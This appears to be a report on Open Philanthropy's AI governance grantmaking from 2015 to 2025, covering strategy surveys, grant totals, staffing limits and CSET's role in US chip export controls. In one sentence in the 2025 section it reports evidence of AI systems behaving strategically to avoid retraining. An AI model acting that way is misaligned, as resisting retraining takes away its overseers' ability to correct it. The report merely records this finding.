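Maas (2022), in *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, sorted the field's opinions into 15 perspectives, leaving the last blank for views he had not thought of. People with an "exploratory" perspective think too little is known to act safely and research must come first, which is close to Open Philanthropy's position on most goals. "Network-building" means training a large, influential community to advise decision-makers in a future critical period. "Partisan" means picking one careful developer and helping it win, and "coalitional" means persuading rivals to build the technology together. "Containing" means delaying the technology or preventing anyone from building it.

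One commenter on the post identified with ten of the perspectives and thought people should pursue more or less all of them. Maas agreed that a mixture was probably the best response to uncertainty, but pointed out that some approaches interfere with each other. For instance, some people want to speak openly to policymakers about AI that matches human abilities, while others would rather not raise it yet. A funder that backs everyone therefore still faces the choice between approaches, because some of its grantees will undo the work of others. Open Philanthropy's habit of funding people who disagreed was a good way to find the strongest arguments, but it had this drawback as soon as grantees moved from research to advocacy.

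Maas favoured a mixture of research, training and flexible institutions by default, but he also said what would change his mind. If transformative AI were extremely close and the chances of making it safe were reasonably good, he would turn to policies written for advanced AI and to work on making the first such system safe. If the chances of making it safe were extremely low, he would turn to containing it. Grantmakers could use these conditions to judge which discoveries should redirect their money. Maas planned a series examining each perspective in turn, but a reader later noticed that it seemed to have stopped after the second post. Maas replied that he was still drafting a report.

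The largest attempt was *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which the think tank Rethink Priorities ran for Open Philanthropy just before ChatGPT's release. Respondents said how they felt about funding for the 53 goals and could suggest others. They also described their "theory of victory", their main plan for how humanity could get through the development of transformative AI with a good and lasting result, and estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and when transformative AI would arrive.

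Of the 229 people invited, 47% replied. The invitations went to nearly four times as many people as Clarke had counted in the field, so either the field had grown quickly or many of those invited worked at its edges. The survey put a long list of plausible goals, the step the planner had been missing, in front of most of the people who had opinions about them. The results could show a funder which goals had wide support and which divided the field, but not who was right. Critics thought the useful work was to reason carefully back from the desired end to the steps needed to reach it, which an opinion poll cannot replace.

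The results came out in March 2023, after the rush of interest in AI had begun, and at first only people who asked for access could see them. One of the organisers said he had approved every request, generally within 24 hours. In July he opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because he had changed his mind about the risks and benefits of sharing it. The restriction probably did little harm, but it made the field's best record of its own opinions slightly harder to find while officials were looking for ideas.

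*Towards best practices in AGI safety* (May 2023) found far more agreement. It put 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do to 92 experts from those companies, universities and civil society. On average, the 51 who replied agreed with every statement, and agreement on some reached 98%. Experts who cannot agree on whether slower AI is safer may still agree on how a company should behave. The survey is limited as evidence about earlier years because it took place after ChatGPT's release, and it asked about companies' duties without asking what each would cost or whether governments should enforce it. Still, it supports the suspicion that doubt about broad goals such as "tighter regulation" hid a good deal of agreement about narrow measures. Nobody seems to have asked experts so directly in 2020, when the answers could have guided more of Open Philanthropy's grants.

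### Whether clarity came before the money

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Muehlhauser's *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023) listed measures that he thought would probably reduce the risk. He recalled his earlier doubts about goals and wrote that much had changed. Under his proposals, chipmakers would have to build security features into advanced chips, the government would track those chips and license large collections of them, and big data centres would have a means of rapid shutdown. Developers of the most capable models would need a licence, strong security and tests by independent auditors, and they would have to report certain accidents. He also proposed export controls on such models, clearer legal liability, public funding for safety and security research, and changing competition law to let companies cooperate on safety.

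This was far more specific than anything he had offered in 2020, when he had no list. It also partly eased his old fear that rules in America and Europe would hand the lead to less careful countries, since licences combined with controls on exporting models and tracking of chips would make that less likely. The United States had also restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines in October 2022, and he took this as a model for global rules, in which one country acts first and then persuades the others. Such proposals depend on research like CSET's maps of the chip industry, so the research had probably helped, though he did not say which findings had changed his mind.

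The list still falls short of strategic clarity as he had used the term. He wrote that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, that any of them might do more harm than good, and that many experts opposed each one. As far as he knew, none was detailed enough to put into law immediately. He published the list because many people had been asking him for ideas. He also disclosed that he sat on the board of Anthropic, an AI company that such rules would govern, and that he received no pay or shares for it.

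In 2022 he weakly favoured subsidies for American chip factories and AI research. By April 2023 he weakly expected them to do harm, because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner, though he added that "more analysis could flip me back". A funder that had paid for a campaign for those subsidies in 2022 would have regretted it a year later. This is the best evidence in the record that the caution could protect a funder from a mistake, although it does not show which of his opinions was right.

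The economist Tyler Cowen attacked Muehlhauser's list of ideas. He thought that security features on chips amounted to surveillance of all computing and would drive activity underground. He also complained that the ideas rested on fears nobody had modelled, and asked why Muehlhauser wanted so many regulations but left government subsidies for AI alone. Muehlhauser had criticised the subsidies, though only in a footnote. Cowen's complaint about missing models is harder to dismiss, since Muehlhauser had said that he was leaving out most of his reasoning and that the list should not convince anyone.

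*Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) explains Open Philanthropy's decision to spend more. An internal review that began at the end of 2022 led to a plan to roughly double spending on global catastrophic risks, mainly AI and pandemics, over the next few years.

| Reason for expanding | What had changed | What it says about which policies help |
|---|---|---|
| Less money from others | The FTX Future Fund, a large funder of the same causes, collapsed in late 2022 | Nothing directly |
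| A wider range of possible policies | Governments were passing AI laws, holding summits and founding safety institutes | That governments were more likely to adopt a policy, not that it would do good |
| Higher stakes | Rapid progress led Berger to expect larger effects from AI | That the outcome mattered more, not how to improve it |

Lacking better data, Berger assumed that a field's results grow with the logarithm of its funding, so the next dollar does twice as much good when total funding is half as large. Open Philanthropy had expected another funder, the Future Fund, to eventually give tens of billions of dollars. Without the Future Fund, the estimate of future funding for these causes fell by more than half, so each additional dollar should do more than twice as much good.

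The political change could justify a grant even if nobody had learned anything about the policy itself, but only if the funder already thought the policy was more likely to help than to hurt. Muehlhauser's grant had a 40% chance of good and a 20% chance of equal harm. Suppose that in the remaining 40% of cases the government never adopts the policy. The policy then has a 60% chance of adoption and, if adopted, turns out well two times in three. If a friendlier political climate raises the chance of adoption to 90%, the grant has a 60% chance of good and a 30% chance of harm. Its expected benefit rises from 20 units to 30, which is enough to pass the illustrative bar. If good and harm were equally likely, the grant would still be worth nothing, and if harm were more likely, the friendlier climate would make the grant worse.

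The 2024 account does not rule out that clarity played a part. It covered pandemics and technical research as well as AI policy, and the growth in 2023 was more in staff than in grants. Open Philanthropy also raised its bar for these grants after FTX collapsed, so it still cared about quality. But if the research had settled which policies to support, the account was the natural place to say so. In his remarks about the stakes, Berger said that some of his colleagues had already assumed a high chance of such breakthroughs, while he was persuaded by watching them happen. The forecasts Open Philanthropy had published to guide its own funding evidently convinced its co-chief executive less than events did.

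In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen still saw substantial uncertainty and expert disagreement about how fast AI would progress and how different policies would affect its risks and benefits. But they thought experts agreed more about the worst dangers, and that experiments had begun to supply evidence, for example of AI systems behaving strategically to avoid retraining. Knowledge of the risks had therefore improved more than knowledge of the remedies. They favored trying several approaches and adjusting as they learned. The work they considered valuable included proposals to make large developers adopt safety and security practices, such as California's SB 53. By then Open Philanthropy was willing to support particular rules before the larger questions were settled.

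*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) addresses the same predicament. It argues that some policies would reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation, and that governments should build their own capacity while avoiding heavy regulation in the short term. The planner who replied to Muehlhauser in 2021 had similarly wanted officials to be well equipped to decide when the time came. People could support either proposal without agreeing on whether faster AI is safer.

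## What was spent, and what else limited it

Open Philanthropy spent less on AI governance than it wanted to, partly because it was unsure about its goals. Its staff also cited shortages of suitable people and grantmakers, and the high return they expected on each dollar. Its grants from 2015 to 2022 help show how much each reason mattered.

### The grants by year

Muehlhauser divided the 37 grants on his 2020 list for Open Philanthropy into three classes, according to how much of each grant he thought supported AI governance.

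| Year | Over 90% governance | 35% to 90% | Under 35% | All grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2016 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2017 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2019 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2020 | 14 | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| Total | 22 | 4 | 11 | 37 |

There were more grants in 2020 than in 2019, but the dollar total was higher in 2019 because Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million that January to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives the term as five years, or about $11 million a year. Open Philanthropy later added $8 million for the centre's general costs. Earlier grants devoted to governance were mostly small. In 2018, for example, the Wilson Center, a non-partisan policy forum in Washington, received $400,000 over two years for seminars on AI policy.

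| Year of award | To CSET | Other grants mainly for AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $55 million | None |
| 2020 | None | At least $2.3 million |
| 2021 | At least $8 million | At least $3.1 million |
| 2022 | None | About $27 million |

The $2.3 million covers eight of the fourteen grants in the top class for 2020, and the $3.1 million covers three grants from 2021, so the full totals were higher. The $27 million covers eleven grants and is a generous count, because it includes research on AI trends that was also useful outside governance. It is a little over a third of the $72 million to $75 million that Open Philanthropy awarded for all AI work that year.

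On these figures, CSET received about nine of every ten dollars that Open Philanthropy awarded for AI governance from 2019 to 2021. Its share for 2019 to 2022 was roughly two-thirds, even counting only its first two grants. The CSET grants are evidence against the claim that funders neglected AI governance, but the overall total is weak evidence of generosity toward the field because it mostly reflects support for one think tank. Open Philanthropy's other AI governance grants came to a few million dollars a year until 2022, when they rose to several times their 2020 level.

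Dating grants by the year of award also exaggerates the swings. CSET spent its first grant over several years, so the drop in the table for 2020 does not mean that the money reaching the field collapsed. Open Philanthropy's yearly totals for all AI work were similarly uneven. A straight line fitted to the totals for 2015 to 2021 rises by about $9 million a year, but the totals are so scattered that the rise could be due to chance.

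Muehlhauser's classes make the total for governance hard to estimate. He chose the cut-offs for convenience, described the shares as guesses and wrote that they played no official part in budgeting. The largest grant in the middle class was $30 million for OpenAI in 2017. Governance's share of that grant could be anywhere from 35% to 90%, or $10.5 million to $27 million, and the difference is about seven times the $2.3 million counted for 2020. The bottom class included general grants to organisations with wide interests, such as the Future of Humanity Institute and 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. Governance might have received anywhere from almost none of that money to a third of it.

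The list is also incomplete. It leaves out, for example, $100,000 that Good Ventures awarded to the Future of Life Institute in October 2019 and filed partly under AI. Open Philanthropy also sometimes revised amounts years later. In April 2024 it updated a 2022 grant to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) from $4.8 million to $5.1 million. The totals are good enough to show that one year was several times larger than another, but not to settle smaller differences.

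### What the money paid for

Muehlhauser had described four kinds of work he wanted to fund. Sorting the grants into them takes some judgement, since a group like GovAI both does research and trains people. The table below leaves out CSET, which would belong in the second row, and includes only grants mainly for governance or for research on AI's future.

| Kind of work | Amount, 2016 to 2022 | Main recipients |
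|---|---|---|
| Research on how AI may develop and which goals would help | $18.9 million | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Rethink Priorities, Epoch |
| Policy analysis, advice and training for governments | $9.7 million | CNAS, Wilson Center, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace |
| Bringing people into the field | $3.4 million | GovAI, holders of AI policy scholarships |
| Work for a particular policy or standard | $1.1 million | WestExec, Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative |

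Open Philanthropy put most of the money into research, as it said it would. About 70% of the research money went to MIT in a single $13.3 million grant in March 2022, for work on trends in AI and their effects. Epoch, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, received almost $2 million that year. So most of the research money went to learning how AI was developing, and much less to learning which policies would help.

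Some of the largest grants of 2022 grew out of small ones. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave CNAS $24,350 to explore projects on AI governance and another $116,744 for work by Paul Scharre, who studies AI and security there. Two years later CNAS received the much larger grant already mentioned, which Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* describes as three years of support.

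The Wilson Center's funding grew in a similar way. After the first seminars, Good Ventures' grant *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (June 2020)* provided $496,540 for more. Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program*, a copy of Open Philanthropy's description, lists a further $291,214 to pilot a course on AI policy. The course received about $2 million in January 2022.

Open Philanthropy tried organisations out with small grants and funded more work when the first went well. This is a sensible way to choose grantees, but it is slow. Even CNAS, an established think tank, took about two years to go from a planning grant to a programme. A funder that starts with small trials will spend little in its first years even if it knows exactly what it wants.

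The row for particular policies holds about 3% of the money in the table, or about 1% if CSET is included. The largest item was a contract with WestExec, a Washington consulting firm. Longterm Wiki's *WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems* lists it as $540,000 to produce and distribute a report on how the US Department of Defense should improve and pay for its testing of deep learning systems (AI that learns its behaviour from large amounts of data). Improving such testing was one of the few goals Muehlhauser already trusted, and the report addressed the department directly.

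The other recipient was the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on catastrophic risks. According to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — AI Standards*, it received $300,000 in July 2021 to help develop and implement AI safety standards, and another $210,000 in April 2022. Neither WestExec nor the Berkeley charity was funded to campaign for a law.

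### The same funder in other fields

Open Philanthropy was much bolder about policy where it had made up its mind. Berger wrote in 2024 that it had been the largest national funder of the American YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement since 2015. The movement wants laws that make it easier to build homes, and he credited Open Philanthropy's grantees with helping to win major housing reforms in Washington state and California. Around the beginning of 2022, Open Philanthropy gave Abundant Housing LA $80,000 for a project titled "Lawmaker Engagement". None of its AI grants was so openly aimed at legislators.

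It did the same in other causes. Open Philanthropy was a major supporter of Proposition 12, the California ballot measure that set the strictest farm animal welfare rules in the country, and it helped pay for the law's successful defence before the Supreme Court. In September and October 2019, Good Ventures made at least eight grants for criminal justice reform, worth $4 million, including $3 million for the Texas Organizing Project Education Fund and $170,000 for a coalition seeking to end money bail in Illinois. Those two months of grants exceeded the $2.3 million counted for AI governance in all of 2020. A few months later, Open Philanthropy gave another $1.5 million to the Movement Voter Project, also for criminal justice reform.

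Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for political work on housing and criminal justice and knew how to do so lawfully, so a general dislike of politics cannot explain why its AI portfolio had so little advocacy. But those two fields also had campaign groups ready to receive money. The contrast therefore does not show whether Open Philanthropy stayed out of AI advocacy because it doubted the goals or because it found few capable advocates.

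### Too few people who shared the concern

The first obstacle Muehlhauser described in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* was that hardly anyone was sympathetic to longtermism, and fewer still had the interests, skills and experience to work on AI governance from that point of view. He estimated that a few thousand people would call themselves primarily longtermist. The estimate started from about 6,500 active effective altruists, of whom 40% had named the long-term future as their top cause in a 2019 survey, which gives about 2,600. For comparison, the United States had about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters and about 3.3 million self-described vegetarians who reported never eating meat.

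Clarke guessed that about 60 people worked on AI governance out of concern for its very long-term effects, and a group that small could use little money. If each cost $200,000 a year in salary and overheads, an invented but plausible figure, a funder could have paid for all of them with $12 million a year, about as much as CSET's first grant provided annually. More money would have raised salaries or paid for people who did not share the concern.

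Muehlhauser wrote that the vast majority of his governance grants supported work by people who, as far as he knew, were not sympathetic to longtermism. But he had trouble finding good grants of this kind because he did not know which goals to ask for. With clear goals, he wrote, he could have funded anyone who pursued them effectively, whatever their philosophy. For example, a funder that wants better testing of military AI can pay a consulting firm to argue for it, but a funder unsure of its goals needs people who will look for the right ones on its behalf, and there were very few of them in 2021.

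The shortage of people and the lack of clarity therefore made each other worse, and improving either one would have been enough for spending to grow. The shortfall cannot be split between them, for instance half and half. Their interaction also weakens the idea that the shortage of people was an independent constraint. Washington had plenty of lawyers, former officials and security analysts, who were scarce only for a funder that wanted them to share its outlook or could not yet tell them what to work on.

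Open Philanthropy could also have done more to relieve the shortage. In 2020 it gave $593,540 in scholarships for people preparing for AI policy careers, and in 2021 Muehlhauser advertised its new Technology Policy Fellowship, which was open to people who knew little about how policy is made. Its 2022 grants included about $2 million for the Wilson Center's course and $239,000 for a policy fellowship at Georgetown. That year it also awarded about $72 million to expand the effective altruism movement and the wider community concerned with the long-term future, through student groups, summer programmes, career advice, offices and regranting. This was more than twice what it spent on AI governance.

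Some of the people this money reached probably went into AI policy, and Open Philanthropy had reason to think that growing the community would help all its work on catastrophic risks. But many of them were students, who would need years of work before they could advise a senator. Midcareer specialists would have been useful sooner, but the grants aimed at them were small by comparison. The size of the community growth budget also suggests that Open Philanthropy had enough money to build capacity, but it chose to build general capacity first.

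### Too few people to make the grants

Berger admitted in his 2024 review that Open Philanthropy had "hired too slowly" for its work on global catastrophic risks, mostly AI and pandemics. Grantmaking in this portfolio grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while programme staff only doubled, so each staff member was handling about three and a half times as much as before. As a result, he wrote, the organisation did not have enough staff to take all the opportunities that appeared as more people noticed the risks of AI.

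Berger did not say whether the sevenfold rise was in grants or dollars, but he probably meant grants. CSET's first grant and a $19.5 million one to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security already come to nearly $75 million for 2019, and seven times that is more than $520 million. Open Philanthropy's 2022 awards for AI and for community growth came to less than $150 million together, so biosecurity would have had to receive an improbably large sum to make up the rest. If he was counting grants, the rise reflects a heavier workload but is weak evidence of how fast the money grew. Open Philanthropy awarded less for AI governance in 2022 than in 2019, because the 2019 total included CSET's first grant.

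The grant descriptions also suggest how few people did the work. Muehlhauser investigated the grants to CSET, the 2020 grants to CNAS, the grant for the Wilson Center's pilot course and a $67,000 planning grant to Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. Longterm Wiki's *Center for International Security and Cooperation — AI Accident Risk and Technology Competition* describes the Stanford grant as paying to explore possible projects. One person finding, investigating and writing up such grants, while also spending hundreds of hours discussing strategy, will not make many.

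Staff time limits the number of grants more than it limits the dollars. The CSET grant was about 800 times as large as a planning grant, and it surely took Muehlhauser longer to investigate, but hardly 800 times longer. A few more grants the size of CSET's would have taken Open Philanthropy past any reasonable spending target with the staff it had. It did not find them, probably because few people could both run a large policy institute and win Open Philanthropy's trust. CSET had Jason Matheny, who had directed the US intelligence community's research agency. Staffing is therefore a good explanation of why there were few small and medium grants, but a weaker one of why the total was low.

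Slow hiring was also partly a choice. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy's careful, intense hiring process had served it well in many respects. He added that there was no large profession to recruit from because other funders had neglected catastrophic risks. The four most senior people on the catastrophic risks side had all been there for years, three of them for at least eight, and he took this as a sign that the organisation had given others too few chances to lead. It began to catch up in the autumn of 2023, when it advertised *AMA*, a public question session with six of its staff, to attract applicants for more than 20 new positions. Berger expected to fill 10 to 15 of them in that round.

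More grantmakers would have found only a limited number of good projects. Peter Favaloro, who made grants for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had limited this work too much. But when he and his colleagues looked for what they were missing, they were "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants there were. He was describing technical research some years after 2020, when the field was larger and better known. In 2020, Muehlhauser similarly attributed his uneven spending on governance more to which opportunities happened to be "available and discovered" than to staff time. More staff would have discovered more opportunities, though, so staffing may still have been part of the reason.

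### A bar that moved

The funding bar could also have kept spending low. Muehlhauser wrote in 2021 that when an opportunity fell below the bar, he preferred to let the money go to another cause or save it for later, though the bar for longtermist grants was still unsettled.

The bar for funding was not especially high in the years just before ChatGPT. Around the beginning of 2022, Open Philanthropy gave $23.2 million for Wytham Abbey, an event venue near Oxford where people working on catastrophic risks could hold workshops and conferences. That was nearly as much as all of that year's grants for AI governance. Berger later explained that large promises from FTX had made money seem plentiful and lowered Open Philanthropy's bar, and that the grant would no longer pass. He did not think this alone made it a mistake, because if none of a funder's grants look worse after its expected money halves,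 it has not been "spending aggressively enough". He regretted the damage to the reputation of others.

The purchase shows that neither a lack of money nor a uniformly strict standard can have kept Open Philanthropy from spending more on AI policy in 2022. Different teams handled the two kinds of grant and may have applied the bar differently, but the organisation was willing to spend tens of millions of dollars on something that had an uncertain benefit and seemed unlikely at the time to do serious harm. Policy advocacy could do serious harm, so it looked worse under the same bar.

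Berger also estimated that the number of projects good enough to fund had been growing by about 50% a year, as more people came to work on catastrophic risks. At that rate, the number would grow about 3.4-fold in three years. If the sevenfold rise was in the number of grants, Open Philanthropy was catching up with projects it had earlier missed, accepting weaker ones, or probably both. Even when its bar was low, it made hardly any grants for particular AI policies.

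In 2025, critics of AI safety funders argued that the bar for funding had been inexact. They said grantmakers judged most governance proposals informally, without written criteria, and were better placed to see the merits of research and friendly with some of the researchers. The complaint was about the whole field of funders, and nobody has shown that these problems biased particular decisions in earlier years. If the critics are right, though, some of the preference for research over advocacy came from habit, and better knowledge of policy would not have changed it much.

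### How far each reason goes

Open Philanthropy also funded biosecurity out of concern for catastrophic risks, so comparing the two fields helps to separate the explanations. Around February and March 2020 it recommended six biosecurity grants worth $15.9 million, including $8 million for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. In the same weeks it recommended $1.1 million in AI policy funding, for the scholarships and the WestExec contract. Longtermists were scarce in biosecurity too, and Berger's complaint about slow hiring covered both fields. A shortage of longtermists or grantmakers therefore does not explain such a large gap.

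Two other differences remain: biosecurity had established organisations able to absorb millions of dollars, and Muehlhauser thought its goals were easier to agree on. The pandemic was also beginning, but only one of the six grants, for $250,000, was specifically for COVID-19. The early weeks of 2020 are a small sample, and choosing January 2019 instead would reverse the comparison with AI because of CSET. Even so, the comparison suggests that the lack of institutions in AI governance mattered at least as much as the number of sympathetic individuals. Open Philanthropy could create such an institution, as it had with CSET, but only when it found someone to lead it.

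Doubt about goals seems a poor explanation of the level of spending. In 2022, grants for AI governance outside CSET rose to several times their level of two years earlier, though experts were still divided on the goals that autumn. Open Philanthropy evidently did not need to resolve its doubts to spend far more. It needed larger and more experienced grantees, some of which its own small grants had helped to prepare. It also had a lower bar for grants and a growing community of applicants.

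Sign uncertainty explains the mixture of grants much better. Even in 2022, with so much money available, the grants went to research, analysis and training, and the work closest to advocacy received $210,000. Staff shortages would have reduced every kind of grant. A high bar would have done the same unless something made advocacy look worse than the rest, as sign uncertainty did. A scarcity of advocates probably contributed, but a funder that wanted them could have paid existing organisations to take up the subject, as it had paid CNAS to take up AI governance.

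The grant records don't show how much advocacy Open Philanthropy would have funded if capable groups had asked, because they list only approved proposals. They would not include any advocate Muehlhauser turned down, any proposal nobody had time to read, or any group that nobody founded because the largest funder seemed to want research.

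## Large bets made without clarity

Open Philanthropy's staff explained two of its largest AI grants at length. In 2017 they recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory little more than a year old, and in 2019 they recommended $55 million to launch CSET. They recommended both before they knew which AI policies, or which way of developing AI, would do more good than harm. In each case they trusted the people running the institution, who then pursued aims that experts still argue about.

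### The case for a new think tank

Open Philanthropy's staff expected that if AI research kept up its pace, governments would come under growing pressure to act, through large funding decisions or regulation. Whether such action would help depended on details nobody could foresee in January 2019, so the staff wanted policymakers to have good advice on whatever questions arose. According to the grant page, they saw CSET as their best chance for some time to fill one of the most important gaps they knew of.

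Open Philanthropy's staff also worried that a single-minded pursuit of technological superiority in Washington could make the dangers of AI much worse. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, had argued in his report *Technology Roulette* that national security officials pay too much attention to superiority. A country with the best weapons can still suffer an accident, or slide into an arms race or a war that nobody planned, as in 1914. Open Philanthropy agreed and had paid for outreach about the report. Its staff hoped that better-informed officials would guard against these dangers.

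The case for the grant rested largely on Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director. Before recommending it, staff asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policy about him, on condition of anonymity. He sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018. His years of work in global health suggested that he shared the funder's interest in doing the most good per dollar, and staff believed he combined this outlook with government experience "to a unique degree". His founding team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese science, a former chief judge of the military appeals court and a former Pentagon cyber official. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied the Chinese AI industry in Beijing.

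The staff also published their reservations. The grant could easily be too early to produce useful advice, because the benefits and dangers of advanced AI were still speculative. CSET could prompt premature regulation by drawing attention to AI and security. Karnofsky had feared this harm in 2016, but the staff believed that CSET shared their caution. The staff would have to reconsider their support if Matheny left. A new organisation was also likely to run into unforeseen problems.

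They did not list the risk that CSET's advice might add to the rivalry between the United States and China, which later became the main criticism of CSET. They had mentioned arms races only as a reason to make the grant.

### Growth, and the departure of the director

Open Philanthropy added to its support for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology twice in 2021. Good Ventures records the January grant, and its *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records the larger one.

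| Award date | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55 million | Five years |
| January 2021 | $8 million | Not stated |
| August 2021 | $38.92 million | Three years |
| Total | $101.92 million | |

CSET gave slightly different figures. It announced that Open Philanthropy had increased its grant by $42 million, which brought total funds for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million. The totals agree, but the two awards of 2021 add up to $46.9 million, and the August award alone was $38.9 million. The $42 million may combine the August award with part of the January one. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) puts Open Philanthropy's support for 2019 to 2021 at $97 million, which is the sum of $55 million and $42 million. CSET also had smaller funders, including the Hewlett Foundation, so its "more than $100 million"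 may include some of their money. The gap is about 5% and does not affect the argument.

Open Philanthropy awarded this $46.9 million in the same year that Muehlhauser found little agreement among experts about goals. Despite his doubts, he and his colleagues gave the money to an institution they trusted.

Matheny left for the White House in March 2021. Open Philanthropy had said that his departure would make it reconsider, but in August it made its second-largest grant to CSET. Its description of the January award named Matheny as the leader, while the August description named nobody. Dewey Murdick, the founding director of data science, had by then taken charge. Open Philanthropy's staff presumably decided that CSET could manage without its founder. They may also have seen Matheny's appointment as a success, because one of CSET's stated goals was to prepare people for key government roles.

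By the time of its announcement, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. That made it nearly as large as the whole longtermist field, which Clarke estimated a few months later at about 60 people, though few CSET staff were longtermists. Murdick credited the long grant, which let researchers choose important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. Former staff were working for the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress.

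In a review of 2022, CSET reported 21 new staff and four researchers starting year-long fellowships in government. It also listed policies that followed its recommendations, such as easier visas for technical specialists and a law subsidising American chip factories. For most of these policies, the evidence of CSET's influence is only that it proposed something and the government later did it. The evidence is better for a ban on sales of certain foreign communications equipment, because the Federal Communications Commission cited a CSET report when it imposed the ban.

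### From chip studies to export controls

CSET's most influential work probably concerned semiconductors. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) argued that if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands stopped selling China specialised manufacturing equipment, then even with heavy subsidies it could hardly hope to build advanced chip factories, or keep them running, in the years ahead. Advanced weapons and many surveillance tools depend on the best chips, which only American, Taiwanese and South Korean firms then made. Khan and Flynn reasoned that if China kept depending on those firms, democracies could target their export controls at dangerous uses and users.

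Flynn, the co-author, had in 2017 reported a wide consensus against proposing concrete policy too early. The paper appeared in April 2020, fifteen months after Open Philanthropy's grant.

CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* extended the argument to other "chokepoints", inputs such as design software and advanced materials that China needs and for now can buy only from the United States and its allies. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* recommended that the United States join the Netherlands and Japan in barring exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, and work with South Korea and Taiwan on targeted controls over the chips themselves. Equipment makers might lose revenue at first, but CSET expected them to recover as the United States and its allies built new factories.

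On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced a rule that restricted China's ability to buy or make advanced chips, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023). The rule stopped companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips in China, and barred Americans from supporting some advanced chip production there without a licence.

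The rule had the same broad aim as CSET's proposals, but CSET had wanted joint action with allies, and the United States acted alone at first. CSET had also recommended targeted controls on chips, whereas the rule cut off a whole class of them. In July 2022 CSET had circulated a warning that earlier unilateral restrictions on satellite exports had damaged American industry. In its review of that year, CSET claims only to have "actively contributed to export control discussions".

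Several people connected with CSET were closer to the decision than that phrase suggests.

| Person | Role at CSET | Government post | Link to the chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director | White House, March 2021 to June 2022 | Urged Congress in 2020 to restrict chipmaking equipment jointly with allies; left four months before the rule |
| Ben Buchanan | Director of the CyberAI project | White House, on loan from Georgetown | The news outlet Semafor called him one of the "key architects" of the controls |
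| Saif Khan | Author of the main chip studies | National Security Council from April 2021, later the Commerce Department | Argued for the controls in print before he joined |
| Kevin Wolf | Senior fellow from February 2022 | None in 2022; had run export administration at the Commerce Department | Defended the rule after its release |

In *DeepSeek vs Deep State*, Davis adds Emily Weinstein and Will Hunt, senior advisers at the Commerce Department by early 2025, whom he calls apparent architects of the system. He is a hostile critic, but he lists specific posts.

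Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) goes further and claims that the ban "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET. The evidence shows only that people who had argued for such controls at CSET later held jobs in which they could shape them. It does not show that anyone at CSET instructed them, and officials often act on ideas they held before taking office. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff.

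Others wanted the policy for their own reasons. Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, named Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, as an architect of the rule. The commission on which Matheny sat, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had recommended keeping the United States at least two generations ahead of China in chips. A government with these advisers might well have restricted chips without any think tank. CSET probably made the controls easier to design, and perhaps made them happen sooner, because it had detailed studies of the supply chain ready and people who knew them.

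Critics have also suggested a financial motive. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in early 2021, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the controls. Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that borrowed staff might be shaping federal policy to suit their organisations' funders. A financial motive probably doesn't explain CSET's position, because Khan and Flynn published their proposal before Anthropic existed. But the appearance of a conflict led Moskovitz to move his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025.

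### Whether the controls reduce risk

People dispute whether the controls hold back Chinese AI and whether holding it back makes a catastrophe less likely. Most of the published evidence is about the first question.

Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, thought the administration had got the scope and timing right despite some flaws. In January 2025 Toner, by then a former member of OpenAI's board, defended the controls, saying that lifting them would be a "huge victory" for China and the AI company DeepSeek, which regard access to the chips as a strategic necessity (Goldman 2025, *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip*).

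The results have been mixed. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the restrictions had limited China's access to the equipment it needs for its next generation of chips. But China had also increased its own investment and was buying less from American firms, which need the revenue to pay for new technology. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares the controls with CoCom, through which the United States and its allies limited technology sales to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's list of restricted goods grew over time, which weakened enforcement and tempted members to defect, and the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. The article considers the present controls similarly porous.

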